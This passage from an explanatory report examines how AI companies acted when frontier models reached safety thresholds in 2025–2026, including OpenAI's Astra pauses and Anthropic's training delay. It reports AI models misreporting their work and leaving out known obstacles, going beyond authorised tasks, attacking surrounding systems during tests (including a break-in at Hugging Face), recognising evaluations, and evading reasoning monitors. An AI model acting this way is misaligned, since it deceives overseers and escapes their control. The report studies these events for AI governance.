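OpenAI paused only the internal work with Astra where security fell short of a stricter new standard. The standard included isolated test environments, limits on network access and stronger protection for the model's weights. OpenAI also began to monitor every use of Astra with tools, including uses outside training and testing. On 18 August, OpenAI reported that a significant number of Astra projects were still paused. It was moving safety and alignment work to the secure environments first.

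A second slowdown overlapped with this one. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, and held back its largest reinforcement learning run until 28 August. The attack prompted that pause, so the threshold was not the only reason for OpenAI's caution that month.

OpenAI meanwhile gathered more evidence about Astra. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported before.

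Experts also tested Astra against a well-protected browser and operating system. Astra built an attack that escaped the browser's isolation and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's permissions to full control.

On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold. One way to meet it is to develop exploits in "many" hardened critical systems, but the examples OpenAI published come from browser software and one operating system. The company may have had unpublished evidence, or it may have inferred that a model with these skills could attack other systems too. That inference seems reasonable but requires judgement, and OpenAI's announcements don't identify who made it.

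OpenAI also had to decide whether the safeguards were good enough. In tests where people tried to trick the model into helping with attacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI had further filters in case the model did not refuse.

Another test recreated the circumstances of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI gave each model extremely hard hacking tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead. Sol tried this in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. Astra's result still leaves some doubt, since even 100 tests without a failure would be consistent with a true failure rate of about 3%. Astra may also have recognised that it was being tested. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes it as already highly aware of being evaluated.

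OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* acknowledges that models of Astra's class could evade one of the safeguards, the monitors that read their written reasoning, at least when testers told them to try. OpenAI wrote that it took the trend seriously, though Astra was less likely than Sol to break security rules overall.

The limited rollout began on 3 September, the date on OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), 27 days after the first announcement and two days after the determination. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards might also mistakenly stop ordinary customers' legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security.

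If OpenAI had waited for proof before tightening its controls, it would have developed a Critical model under the old controls for another 25 days. Later tests confirmed the warning, which makes this the best practical evidence so far for acting when a company can't rule danger out.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's next model

OpenAI announced on 28 September that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved deceptively more often than its predecessor in internal tests. In some tests it misreported what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" in these areas. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1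 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*, OpenAI planned to keep the underlying model and train it further.

No capability threshold required this decision, though the framework may have influenced it. OpenAI had written that a model with Astra's hacking ability needs protection against its own unauthorised actions as well as against malicious users. That protection would have been harder to provide for a model that strayed further from its instructions. In November, OpenAI described the decision as an example of holding a model back when more time is needed to meet the company's safety standards.

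OpenAI has not published the bar that Jain mentioned, so outsiders cannot check either the shelved model or its successor against it. On 17 November, 50 days later, the company released GPT-6.2 Astra (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). OpenAI's safety report, quoted by thezvi, found that this model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. That resembles one of the faults for which OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1, though the newer model may still have been much better than the shelved one.

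GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model OpenAI released to the public at its High threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI announced the rating and heightened monitoring with the release, but gave no date for the evidence behind the rating.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives OpenAI a fair amount of credit but argues that a private company shouldn't decide whether its own potentially dangerous product reaches the public. The sequence of releases supports this argument, because OpenAI set the standard, applied it to one model and then judged that the next model had met it.

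Anthropic held back at an earlier stage, postponing the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei announced the delay on 30 November. In The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, he says that no incident prompted it and that Anthropic will extend it if safety and security haven't improved enough by January. Staff used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems. Diario TI reports that dozens of technical employees moved to safety and security work and that more than 100 others, including leaders of capabilities work, would follow.

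The delay does not appear to have been a response to Anthropic's determination on 10 November that it met its threshold for automated research. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the share filing of 26 October. Anthropic said in the filing that the delay was to protect the model's weights from theft. Its policy did not require the delay, but since April it has explicitly allowed Anthropic to pause whenever it thinks a pause appropriate.

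The author mainly objects that outsiders can't verify a delay when Anthropic is the only source for both the original and new dates. The author still believes that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. That risk makes the October disclosure better evidence than the November essay, although the disclosure doesn't confirm the exact length of the delay.

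Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models. The company also decided to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, except for safety work. That is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants the law to require. He presented both measures as experiments, so the company could end them without breaking a promise.

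An earlier delay may have set Anthropic back more. Tech Trenches reports that the company held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and that Amodei later wrote that this had probably used up much of a lead of several months. thezvi accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that puts it at a disadvantage, but adds that at other times it doesn't, and that sometimes circumstances leave it no choice.

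### Releases with late or missing reports

OpenAI released some products before publishing their safety results. It launched deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports, weeks before it published the system card, which reports the model's capabilities and risks. *Open AI CEO Sam Altman* (2025), a reposted press report, also describes criticism of a December 2024 safety report that contained results for a different version of the model from the one OpenAI released.

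OpenAI defended its conduct in each case. It wrote in the system card for deep research that it had completed safety tests and governance reviews before the launch. In the December case, involving its o1 model, it argued that the earlier results still applied because the later versions had only small changes. When it released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, a spokesperson said that the model was not at the frontier, so it didn't need one.

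OpenAI's reply about GPT-4.1 is reasonable if the model was no more capable than those it had already assessed. But "frontier" then becomes an unwritten threshold, and OpenAI decides which models fall below it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, noted at the time that no law required these reports.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025, about three weeks before publishing the first model card for it. Google said that the release was experimental and that it had already tested the model for safety. During those weeks, the public was using a model that had passed, or would later pass, an alert level for hacking, and Google had not published any safety results for it.

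Companies may finish their evaluations on time and take weeks to write them up, so a late report doesn't prove that the tests were late. But the public can't tell whether they were until the report appears, when people are already using the model.

Other criticism concerns the tests themselves. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* cites reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, who was then responsible for preparedness, replied that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance". Automated tests can do more in a week than people can, but they are less useful for the expert-led work that was part of the case for Astra's Critical rating.

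### How much the written rules mattered

Astra is the only case in which a company published close dates for both the evidence and the action. OpenAI acted within a day of reaching its conclusion. Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent had protections from the first day only because the companies had prepared them in advance. A company that began building its filters after the test result would have had to delay the release or release the model without them.

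Written thresholds seem to have mattered most during that preparation. Staff could see from them which safeguards a future model would need, and had a reason to build those safeguards before anyone was waiting for the product. When the evaluation results arrived, managers still had to decide whether the rule applied and whether the safeguards were sufficient.

In these cases, no written rule clearly stopped a release that managers wanted to make. Claude 3.7 Sonnet comes closest, since Amodei accepted a delay he found painful, but the model was then cleared in testing. Opus 4 and Astra went on sale once their developers judged the protections adequate. The longest delays came from decisions that no capability threshold required.

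Managers' judgement has also failed. Constantin reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had not monitored the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do. A rule requiring monitoring for every test with tools would not have depended on the company's estimate. OpenAI adopted such a rule for its most capable models after the attack.

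Companies have other motives for caution. Andrew Freedman of the non-profit Fathom argues in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left if it had not paused in August. Several of its safety leaders had already left. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign.

Companies appear to have often acted as a precaution. Anthropic did so with Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out a danger, and OpenAI did the same with ChatGPT agent, GPT-5.3-Codex and Astra. Only the Astra warning led to a published confirmation, so outsiders can't calculate how many of the others were false alarms. The burden of the precautions also varied widely. A filter on biology questions inconveniences few customers, whereas OpenAI wrote that its new research security in August had caused "great cost and delays".

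The companies chose to publish most of these cases, and they have more reason to publicise a precaution than a lapse. If a test result reached a threshold and managers dismissed it as a false alarm, outsiders would probably never hear of it. The public learned about the Claude 3.7 Sonnet delay from journalists, which suggests that other cases have gone unreported. The table therefore can't show how often companies act when a result reaches a threshold. For OpenAI's ratings, the table names the company's leadership because OpenAI's framework gives leadership the final say.

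| Case | Evidence | Threshold | Who decided | Action | Days from evidence to action | Required or chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | Safety team's warning about biological weapons | Anthropic's weapons threshold | Amodei | Held the launch for more tests, then released | Not published; the tests took almost 7 | Assessment required; extra time chosen |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, spring 2025 | Hacking tests | Alert level below Google DeepMind's cyber threshold | Not published | Sped up work on protections | Not published | Response plan required; contents chosen |
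| Claude Opus 4, 22 May 2025 | Tests that could not rule out dangerous help | Anthropic's weapons threshold | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Released with stronger filters and security | Not published | Required |
| ChatGPT agent, 17 July 2025 | No definitive evidence of dangerous help | High, biology | OpenAI's leadership | Released with biology safeguards | Not published | Rating chosen; safeguards then required |
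| GPT-5.3-Codex, 5 February 2026 | Could not rule out the threshold | High, cybersecurity | OpenAI's leadership | Released with monitoring and limits on advanced use | Not published | Rating chosen; safeguards then required |
| GPT-6 Astra, 7 August 2026 | A few days of tests and expert opinion | Critical, cybersecurity, not ruled out | OpenAI's leadership | Paused work that lacked strict controls | 1 from the conclusion | Chosen before the rule strictly applied |
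| GPT-6 Astra, 1–3 September 2026 | New exploits against a browser and an operating system | Critical, cybersecurity, confirmed | OpenAI's leadership | Limited release with stronger safeguards | 27 from the warning; 2 from the determination | Safeguards required; OpenAI judged them sufficient |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 28 September 2026 | Deception and unauthorised actions in tests | Unpublished alignment standard | Not published | Shelved the release | Not published | Chosen |
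| Anthropic's next model, disclosed 26 October, announced 30 November 2026 | No incident; wish for better security and alignment | None | Anthropic; Amodei announced it | Delayed training by at least six weeks | No triggering result | Chosen |
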